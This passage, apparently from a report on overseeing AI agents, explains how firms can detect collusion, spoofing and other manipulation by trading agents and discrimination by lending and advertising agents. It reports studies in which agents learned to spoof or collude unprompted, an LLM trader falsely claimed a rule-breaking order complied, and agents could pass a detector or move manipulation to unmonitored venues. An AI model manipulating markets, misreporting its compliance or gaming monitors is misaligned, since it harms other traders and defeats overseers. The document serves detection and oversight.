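If the umbrella agent responds to a rival's price cuts more strongly than profit-seeking would explain, and a new seller trained against it learns to keep prices high, the shop has good evidence that its agent would make undercutting unprofitable. That evidence would not by itself establish a violation, but it would justify changing the agent, or at least finding out whether it is already keeping prices up in the real market. A strong response alone is weaker evidence, because the price war might not deter a seller who planned to keep its price low for longer.

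If the agent doesn't retaliate, the shop knows only that this version, under these instructions, ignores price cuts of the sizes it tried. Its prices may still not be competitive, because its agent may be keeping them high to avoid punishment by the rival's agent, or both agents may have settled at high prices without any threats. A regret audit on the live data could reveal either problem, so the two kinds of test work best together.

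A negative result also stops being reliable if the agent keeps learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) repeated a one-round deviation test at several stages of training. After 10,000 steps, when prices were still close to the competitive level, only about 41% of the price cuts failed to raise profit. Agents that had learned to punish price cuts by 50,000 rounds mostly still did so in longer runs. The cuts that did raise profit added at most about 1%, so a small error in the simulated demand could reverse the result. The shop would need to repeat the test on later versions of its agent and check whether the result holds under different assumptions about its customers.

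## How would a trading firm notice that its algorithm manipulates the market?

A trading firm needs less outside help to investigate manipulation than a shop needs to investigate collusion. An agent manipulates a market through the firm's own orders, so the firm's log already contains those orders, including the ones the agent cancelled. But manipulative orders are hard to tell apart from honest orders that were also cancelled, because the log doesn't record why each order was placed or cancelled.

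### How fake orders move a price

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy or sell that no one has accepted yet. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, at the same price, the oldest first, a rule called price-time priority. Most of the traders reading the book are now programs. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that high-frequency firms had taken over most of the business of quoting prices by the late 2000s.

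The order book shows why the spoofing agent in the earlier example could sell its 10 futures contracts by adding fake orders to buy 500:

| Price | Before | After the fake orders |
|---|---|---|
| $100.03 | 90 for sale | 90 for sale |
| $100.02 | 10 for sale (the agent's) | 10 for sale (the agent's) |
| $100.00 | 40 wanted | 40 wanted |
| $99.99 | 60 wanted | 560 wanted |

Many programs summarize the book in one number:

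imbalance = (contracts wanted − contracts for sale) / (contracts wanted + contracts for sale)

The imbalance is 0 before the fake orders and (600 − 100) / (600 + 100), or about 0.71, after them. A program that treats this as rising demand buys at $100.02 before the price can go up. Until the agent cancelled the fake orders, someone could have sold to it and left it with unwanted contracts. Price-time priority made that unlikely, because a seller would have had to fill 100 better-priced or older orders before reaching the agent's.

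Fake orders are profitable only in stocks whose prices respond to the order book. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how prices responded to ordinary orders in five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. When the order book went from balanced to completely one-sided, the price moved over the next second by an average of 35% of half the gap between the best buying and selling prices for Intel, and 48% for Microsoft. For Apple, Amazon and Google, it moved by about 3% or less. An agent that trades many stocks could therefore learn to spoof in only some of them, and a spot check of a few stocks could easily miss it.

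### An agent that discovered spoofing

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) showed early on that a trading agent can learn to spoof by itself. The agent traded in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. A thousand of them traded on private estimates of the stock's value, and ten were fast programs that predicted prices from the order book.

Byrd first needed a way to recognize spoofing, which is hard to define in code because each order is acceptable on its own. Byrd wrote a program that spoofed on purpose. It bought stock, placed buy orders just below the best price, waited for other traders to push the price up, then sold the stock and cancelled its buy orders. Byrd split the market's records into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, 3.2% of which came from the spoofer, and trained a neural network to identify the spoofer's sequences. The network used only whether each action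 placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or to sell. On roughly 520,000 sequences held back from training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with a Q-learning agent. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent received seven yes-or-no facts about its situation, such as whether it held stock, and could take six actions, such as buying at once, offering to buy slightly below the market, selling and cancelling. Neither the reward nor the instructions directed it to spoof. The recognizer scored its behaviour from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sequences that looked more like spoofing.

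| Agent | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Has all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Has all six, with a reduced reward for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Has all six, with each choice screened for spoofing | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The agent with all six actions had learned to spoof. Its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of the orders Byrd let it place. It also had rare but enormous losses, probably on days when someone accepted its fake orders.

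The last two rows show Byrd's remedies. One multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by 1 minus the spoofing score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. The other adds each possible action to the agent's recent history before the agent acts, scores the result, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing. Each remedy cut the spoofing score by at least 90% and the profit by about two thirds. They also partly address the problem of having to measure a breach before penalizing it, because a recognizer can learn from examples to detect a breach that no one can fully define.

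Byrd concluded that the corrected agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the other traders' losses leave some doubt. The programs that read the order book (excluding the one closest to the exchange) each lost an average of $1,776 a day when the agent could only buy, sell or wait. They each lost an average of $83,964 a day against the agent with screened choices, which earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one. Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, because the agent had more ways to trade. But the agent may also have found another way to mislead these programs, one that a recognizer trained on a single scripted spoofer scores as harmless. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behavior that the recognizer detects.

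A firm that copied this method would also lose the recognizer as its best test, because an agent trained to get a low score from a recognizer will get one whether or not it has stopped manipulating the market. The firm would need a separate detector, built from different examples, to check the result.

### Trading agents that hold back together

Trading agents can also learn to collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several Q-learning agents had private information about an asset's value. An agent that trades heavily on such information reveals it, because its orders push the price towards the true value. As a group, the agents earn most if each trades lightly. They learned to trade lightly without communicating, and earned more than they would have by competing.

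The economists identified two mechanisms. When there was little random trading by others, an agent could tell from the price that someone had traded too heavily. The agents learned to respond with a period of heavy trading themselves, which made the original heavy trade unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this punishment to work, but the agents still avoided heavy trading because they shared a flaw in how they learned. If a heavy trade lost money through bad luck, the agent lowered its estimate of how profitable such trades were and stopped making them, so it never corrected the low estimate.

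A spoofing detector would not flag this conduct, because every order is genuine. The firm would have to look for missed profit or retaliation, as a shop would with a pricing agent. Without an agreement between the firms, the conduct may well be lawful.

### Testing before release

A trading firm's first defence against manipulation is to test the agent before it trades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which contains the main European rules, requires a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market and make sure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways. Someone designated by senior management must approve its release, and the firm must set limits in advance on its orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses. In the United States, *Regulatory Notice 15-09* from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, suggests similar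 practices, including having people other than the developers run the tests and starting with a small pilot.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios and others on records of past market stress. A replay of past trading can easily miss spoofing because the other traders cannot react to the agent's orders. Fake orders fool no one and earn nothing, so an agent that has learned to spoof may show no benefit from it. Byrd simulated the whole market for this reason.

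A firm can test for manipulation by comparing a strategy's results in a simulated market that reacts to displayed orders and in one that doesn't. Nandi and colleagues run a strategy twice on the same simulated market path. In one run, prices shift when the displayed orders become lopsided, and in the other they don't. If an agent finishes with $900 in the first run and $200 in the second, the extra $700 came from the effect of displayed orders on prices. An honest buyer's orders tend to raise the price it pays, so a large gain from this effect needs an explanation.

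This comparison is a useful complement to a detector because it doesn't depend on recognizing any particular pattern of orders. It does depend on how strongly the simulated prices react, and the Nasdaq figures show how much this reaction varies between stocks. Nandi and colleagues also stress that the gain is not a legal measure. An agent can gain from moving prices and still lose money overall.

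If an agent keeps learning, its earlier test results may no longer be valid. The European regulation requires new tests after a substantial update. In a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), says a firm should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that no one has tested. A firm can avoid this by trading with a frozen policy and testing each new version before it replaces the old one, though it then loses some of the benefit of continuous learning.

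The FCA's findings suggest that firms don't yet rely on this stage to catch misconduct. Some firms focused on whether the algorithm worked and left closer scrutiny of its conduct to surveillance after trading. Firms that used a vendor's algorithm relied on the vendor's simulations.

### Gates, live monitoring and the stop switch

Once the agent is trading, each order passes through automated checks that can reject it before it reaches the market. The European regulation requires limits on an order's price, value and size and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires the system to disable a strategy that has repeated a set number of times, until a person turns it back on. ESMA adds that traders should not be able to override a hard limit by themselves. It also strongly recommends softer limits that warn the trader earlier, and wants monitoring staff to check for unusual trading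 when several warnings occur.

All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate gates, but gates exist mainly to stop mistakes, such as an order with an extra zero. A gate would reject the agent's fake order for 500 contracts only if that was unusually large for the firm, and for many firms it would be ordinary.

Live monitoring is also aimed mainly at accidents. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the algorithm for signs of disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and for this it must know which algorithm sent each order. Compliance staff must either have direct access to this control or be in constant contact with someone who does. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, which takes planning if the agent holds large positions.

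Checks for manipulation are slower. Surveillance systems must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. A fast agent could repeat an illegal strategy thousands of times before anyone receives the first alert.

### What an absence of alerts means

A surveillance alert goes off when orders match a suspicious pattern. A typical rule flags a large order near the best price that the account cancels soon after trading on the other side. The European regulation requires this monitoring to be automated and to cover every order the firm sends, including its clients' orders.

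Nandi and colleagues tested such rules on two LLMs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated 12-minute sessions. Once a minute, the model received the order book and the results of its earlier orders, then chose new orders. In some sessions it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In others it had to make a market by offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices.

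The buying task produced no alerts. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, a trade between two of the model's own orders. Self-matches can happen by accident, but traders have used them deliberately to fake activity. FINRA requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of such trades from a single algorithm. Without gates, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct in its instructions, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions.

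With gates there were no alerts at all, but we can infer little about the models from this, because the gates reject any order that would trade against the account's own orders, so the self-match alert could not have gone off. Sonnet still tried to place such orders 16 times. A firm would have missed these attempts if it counted only alerts and not rejected orders.

The gates also made Sonnet worse at its job, reducing its two-sided fills (the amount it both bought and sold) by about 15%. Of its 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many price levels its orders could occupy and only 16 from self-match prevention. The one-sentence reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate with no detectable loss of fills, but Haiku, which had little to correct, traded less when given the same reminder.

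*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also recorded every order that LLM traders attempted, including those that were rejected. The instructions stated the market's rules, but in an average session the simulator still rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Most of the rejected orders broke a market rule, and the rest failed for lack of cash or stock. Astra's figure is low partly because it placed no orders in over 40% of sessions. In one earlier session, a DeepSeek model noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well past the market's 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

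Too few trials can also produce a clean record. An agent that misbehaves in 5% of sessions has about a one in five chance of completing 30 sessions without an offence. Fixed rules can miss order patterns that their writers did not foresee, so they may never flag an agent that discovers its own strategy.

### How many alerts are real?

A firm could try to catch more manipulation with a detector that learns from examples. Nandi and colleagues trained one that caught all 2,400 test sessions of strategies that a computer search had found for getting past the fixed rules. But it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

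Suppose a firm's agents run 1,000 market-making sessions a month and manipulate the market in two of them. The detector catches both, but also flags 15% of the 998 honest sessions, which is about 150. Only one in 76 of the 152 alerts is real, and reviewing them all at half an hour each would take an analyst nearly two working weeks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 12 alerts, and one in six would be real. When manipulation is rare, the analyst's workload therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on whether the detector catches 95% or 100% of cases.

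Byrd's recognizer raised false alarms on fewer than one in 10,000 honest sequences, but its test data came from the same simulated market as its training data, with the same scripted spoofer. That rate may not hold at a real firm, which has few confirmed cases to learn from and trades against people and programs that behave in far more varied ways.

The firm can learn more from a noisy detector by counting alerts for each version of an agent than by judging each alert separately, because a learned policy tends to repeat its behavior. Over 20 sessions, a detector with a 15% false-alarm rate should flag an honest agent about three times and an agent that always spoofs about 20 times. The firm already has to record which algorithm sent each order, so counting takes little extra work. The count can mislead if an honest agent's normal style resembles manipulation, because the detector will then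 keep flagging that agent by mistake.

### Can a language model read the alerts?

A firm with 152 alerts to review may want to give them to an LLM. Luo and colleagues tested four models on 900 trading records from invented cases of spoofing, wash trading and three other kinds of manipulation. Half of the records were part of the manipulation. The models received each record with up to four neighbouring records on either side.

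The study graded the models by F1, a score that combines the share of real cases found with the share of alerts that are correct. Kimi K3 scored 70.9%, Claude Fable and a set of hand-written rules each scored 70.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra scored just above 60%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2% overall and made no mistakes on spoofing, but it had the advantage over the LLMs of training on 900 labelled examples from the same generator. A firm with good labelled examples may still be better off with the simpler tool.

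The models scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher when account names hinted at the accounts' roles than when the names were neutral, and a real log would not contain such hints. The test also used equal numbers of guilty and innocent records, which makes the models' alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. Fable found about 75% of the guilty records, and about 75% of its alerts were correct, which implies that it flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records. At that rate, 1,000 records with two guilty ones would produce about 250 alerts, more than the detector that the LLM was supposed to relieve.

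A trading agent's explanation can also sway an LLM reviewer. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked four models to judge 128 orders that the simulator had rejected. Fable wrongly approved 8 when it saw the order, the rules and the state of the account. It approved 19 when it also read the agent's explanation, and only 2 when its instructions told it to check the rules explicitly. The other three models showed no clear effect. A firm that uses an LLM reviewer could have it judge each order before it sees the agent's explanation.

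### From an alert to a report

The European regulation requires people to follow up the alerts, and they must know enough about the algorithms to do so and have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The FCA found that firms varied a great deal. In some, compliance staff closely questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave. In others, they knew too little to challenge the traders, or a handful of people had to deal with a large volume of alerts. Some firms reviewed a random sample of closed alerts, which takes little effort and can show whether tired analysts are dismissing real cases.

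A reviewer can ask a human trader why they placed an order. With a learning agent, the reviewer can rerun the frozen policy instead. The surveillance system must be able to replay past orders, so the firm can reconstruct the moment when the agent placed its 500 buy orders and rerun the policy without the 10 contracts it had to sell. If the buy orders disappear, they probably existed to help the sale. If they remain, their purpose may have been to buy. Under American law, the intent of people at the firm would still matter. Under European law, where a misleading effect can be enough, the comparison between reacting and non-reacting markets is more relevant.

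The compliance team then decides what to do, which can include sending the regulator a suspicious transaction or order report, even about the firm's own trading. Every year, the firm must assess all its algorithms and controls. Its risk managers write the report, any internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also review its surveillance system every year, including the rates of false and missed alerts. ESMA wants supervisors to examine how firms account for AI in the yearly assessment of algorithms, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That could be difficult for firms that rent their agents, but the regulation holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy. The FCA found that some firms' assessments did not cover outsourcing at all.

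### Orders that never reach the detector

All of this assumes that the surveillance system receives the orders. At JPMorgan, billions of orders never reached the system. In May 2024, the CFTC (2024) ordered the bank's securities arm to pay $200 million for failing to supervise its business diligently, and the bank admitted the facts about the extent and causes of the gaps. Two banking regulators had already announced penalties of $250 million and $98.2 million in March over the same gaps, according to a CFTC statement. The bank's extra payment to the CFTC was $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Didn’t Monitor Billions of Client Orders, CFTC Says* (2024).

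*J.P. Morgan Agrees to Pay $200M to Settle CFTC Charges* (Katz) reports that in June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered gaps in its order surveillance. No alert had revealed them. Some of the gaps went back to 2014, and they affected at least 30 trading venues. The missing orders came from clients, and the charge was poor supervision, not manipulation. But for up to seven years, the bank's surveillance could not have detected manipulation in those orders.

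A better detector cannot make up for orders it never receives. If it catches 99% of the spoofing in the orders it receives, but receives only 80% of all orders, it will catch about 79% of spoofing that is spread evenly across them. It might catch less of a learning agent's spoofing, which need not be spread evenly. If the firm blocks the suspicious orders it sees, spoofing stays profitable only on the venues it doesn't monitor. An agent rewarded for profit would then learn to spoof only there, without knowing that surveillance exists.

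A firm can also miss manipulation even when each of its surveillance systems works properly. Andrew Adams, a head of trade surveillance at the Royal Bank of Canada, said in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that most systems were built separately for each instrument, desk and venue. If an agent places misleading orders in one market and profits in another, each system captures only half of the strategy. FINRA also advises firms to monitor the combined activity of their algorithms, since two agents can produce a manipulative pattern that neither produces alone.

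The firm can check whether its surveillance system covers all its orders without knowing what the agent has learned. It can count the orders that each exchange received from it and compare the total with the number the system processed. The European regulation already requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. The firm can also insert a harmless, clearly labelled test case into the surveillance feed for each venue and see whether an alert reaches an analyst.

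## How would a company notice that its agent discriminates?

A lender's log contains every decision its agent has made, but one refused loan rarely looks discriminatory because there is nearly always another possible reason for it. Discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions across groups, and the log often doesn't record which group each person belongs to.

### How an agent discriminates without seeing race or sex

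Deleting the column for race or sex doesn't stop an agent from treating groups differently, because the agent can use proxies, which are other data that reveal something about a protected characteristic. In a segregated city, a postcode is a strong clue to race. A women's college on a résumé indicates that the applicant is a woman, which is how Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned to mark women down. An agent can also combine dozens of weak clues, such as an applicant's phone model and favourite shops, none of which would look suspicious by itself.

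The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, describes a proxy of this kind. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at the college they had attended. Two people with the same income and debts could get different interest rates because students from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The state alleged, and Earnest denies, that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. People at Earnest chose that variable, but an agent that searches thousands of variables for predictors of default could find it unaided.

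An agent can also discriminate because one group costs more to reach. Suppose an agent has $100 to advertise a job and its reward is the number of clicks. A click from a man costs 40 cents and a click from a woman costs 50 cents, so $100 buys 250 clicks from men or 200 from women. If there are enough men, the agent will spend everything on them. It can do this without data on anyone's sex, by finding which kinds of page and viewer produce the cheapest clicks.

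### Two experiments with job advertisements

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a real case of this. A small website ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science and technology, and asked for it to be shown to men and women over 18. Facebook's software showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, which is 28% more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

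The economists ruled out the most obvious explanations for why fewer women than men saw the ad. Women who saw it were more likely to click on it than men (0.167% against 0.131%), and women used Facebook more. The gap was also no larger in countries where women had less schooling or fewer jobs. The higher price of reaching women did fit the results. Other advertisers, such as shops, pay extra to reach women, especially younger women, so a careers website with one maximum bid for everyone probably lost more of the auctions for women.

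The website could not have seen this in its bills, because it paid an average of 12 cents per click for both sexes. The price difference affected which auctions it won, and Facebook showed advertisers only one suggested bid for the whole audience unless they asked for more detail. Lambrecht and Tucker then tried to fix the problem by running a separate campaign for each sex, but Facebook refused because federal law doesn't allow job ads aimed at only one sex.

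Cost is only part of the explanation. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to separate the effect of price from the effect of the platform's own predictions. To test price, they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% men for the most expensive.

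To test the predictions, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that every ad faced the same competition. Facebook's task was to get clicks. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

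The platform made these predictions before anyone had reacted to the ads. Ali and colleagues took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, about 60% of the people shown the "male" squares were men, compared with about 45% for the "female" squares. The visible versions had similar audiences. Software must have classified the hidden pictures and chosen an audience to match.

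Facebook reported the sex of each ad's audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used location to measure race. They took voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, and uploaded a list with only white voters from one set of regions and only Black voters from another. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad, except for the roughly 10% who were outside both sets of regions. An employer could use the same method to check its own advertising.

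### What Meta changed

The US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads and settled in June 2022 with a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The department says Meta stopped using a tool for housing ads that found people who "look like" an advertiser's existing customers, and built what it called a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see an ad with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. By the end of 2023, the difference by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing ads covered, and the difference by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81.0%. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and a court was to oversee the arrangement until June 2026. Meta also extended the system to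 job and credit ads.

These targets are based on how often an ad is shown, not on how many different people see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that a platform could therefore meet them without giving many more people access to the opportunity, for example by showing the same ad repeatedly to the same women. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, women who saw the careers ad tended to see it more often than men did, so the number of times it was shown to women understated how many women it had missed. A company that checks its own campaigns should ask for the number of individuals reached.

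### Comparing outcomes between groups

The simplest test of a lending agent is to compare approval rates. The agent in the earlier example favoured applicants who had lived at one address for three years, and approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

adverse impact ratio = 42% / 60% = 0.70

U.S. employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' approval rates as a warning sign, and many lenders have borrowed it. It is only a rough guide, because it ignores the number of applicants. If the agent approved 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 21 of 50 from the other, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent treated both groups alike. With 1,000 applicants from each group and the same approval rates, the gap would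 be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The ratio can also hide a gap. If an agent approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio looks fair at 0.97, but people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The company should compare refusal rates, interest rates and credit limits as well as approval rates. It should also look at who applied. If a marketing agent shows the loan mostly to white people, the company will lend mostly to white people even if the lending agent treats every applicant fairly.

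### Comparing similar applicants

A gap in approval rates doesn't show why the agent produced it. Suppose the company splits 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants by credit score:

| | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 | 480 (80%) | 240 | 192 (80%) |
| Low score | 400 | 120 (30%) | 760 | 228 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) |

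Within each row, the agent approves both groups at the same rate. The whole gap comes from the difference in scores, so there is no sign that the agent treats equally creditworthy people differently because of race. When there are more than one or two factors, analysts use a regression to estimate how much of the gap remains after accounting for all of them together.

The result depends heavily on which factors the company controls for. Leaving out a factor that properly predicts default can make a justified difference look like discrimination, while including the rule that causes the problem hides the gap. For example, the lender's agent would have looked fair if the lender had compared only people who had lived equally long at one address. The company should therefore control only for factors that it can justify separately. Even then, a gap that these factors explain may still be unlawful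 where disparate-impact law applies.

### Changing one detail

If the agent's policy is frozen, the company can test it more directly by changing only the applicant's sex or race in a real application and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the agent is relying on that characteristic, which is good evidence of disparate treatment.

An agent that has no field for race can pass this test and still discriminate, because its decision will be the same whatever race the tester assigns to the applicant. The company has to change proxies for race instead, such as the applicant's postcode, but these often carry legitimate information too. Changing the postcode changes the applicant's likely race, and it also changes the value of the house that secures the loan. If the decision changes, the company needs to investigate further.

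The method works best for LLM agents, which read names, hobbies and personal statements. In a 2024 experiment, Donald Bowen and three co-authors varied only the stated race and credit score in mortgage applications based on real ones, then had language models judge them. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved as often. When the researchers told the model to make the decision without bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

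Later work on hiring suggests that such an instruction is less reliable in practice. In 2025, Jiafu An and three co-authors gave five models about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned details. The models scored women higher than comparable men overall but scored Black men lower, enough to change the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. Someone who checked race and sex separately might have missed that Black men were the group at a disadvantage.

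Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions that had worked in simpler tests still worked in more realistic conditions. They added details to the prompt, such as the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, which is also illegal in American hiring. Removing names didn't always solve the problem, because models could infer race from a candidate's college.

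All these models are older than those a company would use now, so the numbers are a poor guide to a current agent, but the lesson about test conditions probably still applies. As with a pricing agent, the company should test with the exact instructions, documents and tools that its agent has at work, and run each pair many times.

### Looking for a fairer model that works as well

If the agent's decisions disadvantage a group, the company can look for another model that does the job with a smaller gap. Suppose the lender trains the agent again without the address rule:

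| | Original | Without the address rule |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 48% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Approved loans that default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The new version would lead to about ten more defaults per 10,000 loans. Many lenders would accept that, and one that refused would need a good reason in places where a disparate-impact case can depend on whether a fairer alternative was available.

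The company would train hundreds of versions of the model with different inputs and settings, or train the model to reduce the gap and the error together. It would then test the best models on applicants whose data it had not used before, because some of the hundreds will look fairer by luck.

These alternatives seem to be common, though nobody knows how common in lending. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2023 that such alternatives should usually exist, because many models can predict an outcome about equally well while making mistakes about different people. In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported that they could greatly reduce disparities in several public-policy problems, including housing safety and mental health, with almost no loss of accuracy. But their method set different cutoffs for different groups, and a lender that did this by race would risk disparate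 treatment. FinRegLab, a research group, found in 2023 that automated searches gave lenders better options than the older practice of dropping one input at a time.

A civil-rights law firm monitored the online lender Upstart from 2020 to 2024 and searched for alternatives to its model. The firm found a version that reduced the gap for Black applicants, but it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2025 that no formula can settle this kind of dispute, because past data alone can't show exactly how two models will perform on new applicants. They concluded that the legal test would have to be what is reasonable.

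### When the company doesn't know who is who

To make any of the group comparisons, a company needs to know each applicant's group. American mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not ask for it, except in certain legally protected self-tests. Most of these other lenders estimate race instead, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

BISG starts with census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two groups, and that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

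(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 67%

The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname has nothing to do with where they live. It also doesn't account for people who take a spouse's name or neighbourhoods that have changed since the census. It tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian applicants than for Black applicants, because many Black and white Americans share surnames.

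These errors can push the measured gap in either direction, depending on how the lender uses the probabilities. Some lenders count a person as Black only if the probability is at least 80%. This mostly selects people in heavily Black neighbourhoods, who may be poorer than other Black applicants. If the agent approves 36% of this group and 48% of an equal number of other Black applicants, the true approval rate is 42%, but the lender will measure 36%. If the agent approves 60% of white applicants, the lender will measure a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 18.

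Other lenders avoid the cutoff and count our applicant as 67% Black and 33% white. This usually produces the opposite error, understating the gap. In the extreme case, suppose every applicant has a 50% probability of being Black. The agent still approves 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black ones, but each person counts equally towards both groups, so both appear to have an approval rate of 51%.

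Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and three co-authors confirmed this pattern in 2019 with mortgage records that included borrowers' actual race. When they used location as the proxy, assigning race by a probability cutoff generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended on the cutoff, and weighting by probability tended to understate it. A lender should therefore calculate the gap both ways. If it also offers mortgages, it can check its estimates against the race those customers reported, though mortgage customers may differ from its other borrowers. The errors matter less when the lender compares two versions of one agent on the same applicants, but they don't cancel out entirely.

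### Why fairness measures disagree

Even with perfect data, an agent can seem fair by one measure and discriminatory by another. Suppose that, of the 2,000 applicants in the table of credit scores, 90% of those with high scores and 50% of those with low scores would repay a loan, whatever their race. A new agent approves everyone with a high score and nobody else.

| Measure | White applicants | Black applicants |
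|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 60% | 24% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share approved among those who would repay | 73% | 36% |

The agent is fair by the measure in the middle row, because approval means the same thing for both groups, but the bottom row shows that it is badly unfair to Black applicants who would have repaid, who are only half as likely to get a loan. Both calculations are correct. They differ because more Black applicants have low scores, and the agent cannot identify the half of low scorers who are reliable borrowers.

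Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved that this conflict is mostly unavoidable. Unless the groups repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, an agent can't both make its scores equally accurate for each group and make mistakes equally often in each. Better data on people with low scores would narrow the difference, since the agent could then find more of those who would repay.

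The company has to choose a measure that suits the decision and the law, preferably before it sees the results. A disparate-impact case usually begins with the measure in the top row. The measure in the bottom row is closer to what many people mean by fairness, but a lender can't observe it directly because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Some lenders accept the expense of approving a small random sample of people the agent would have refused, to find out how many repay.

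### What Earnest allegedly did not check

Earnest could have run most of these tests. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact or tested the effect of individual inputs such as the college default rate. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a written certificate that any new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but according to the office, no employee ever sent one.

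An agent trained to imitate past decisions can learn a bias that no longer appears in any written rule. The Earnest investigation illustrates this risk. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override its refinancing model, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The state alleged that Earnest later designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions.

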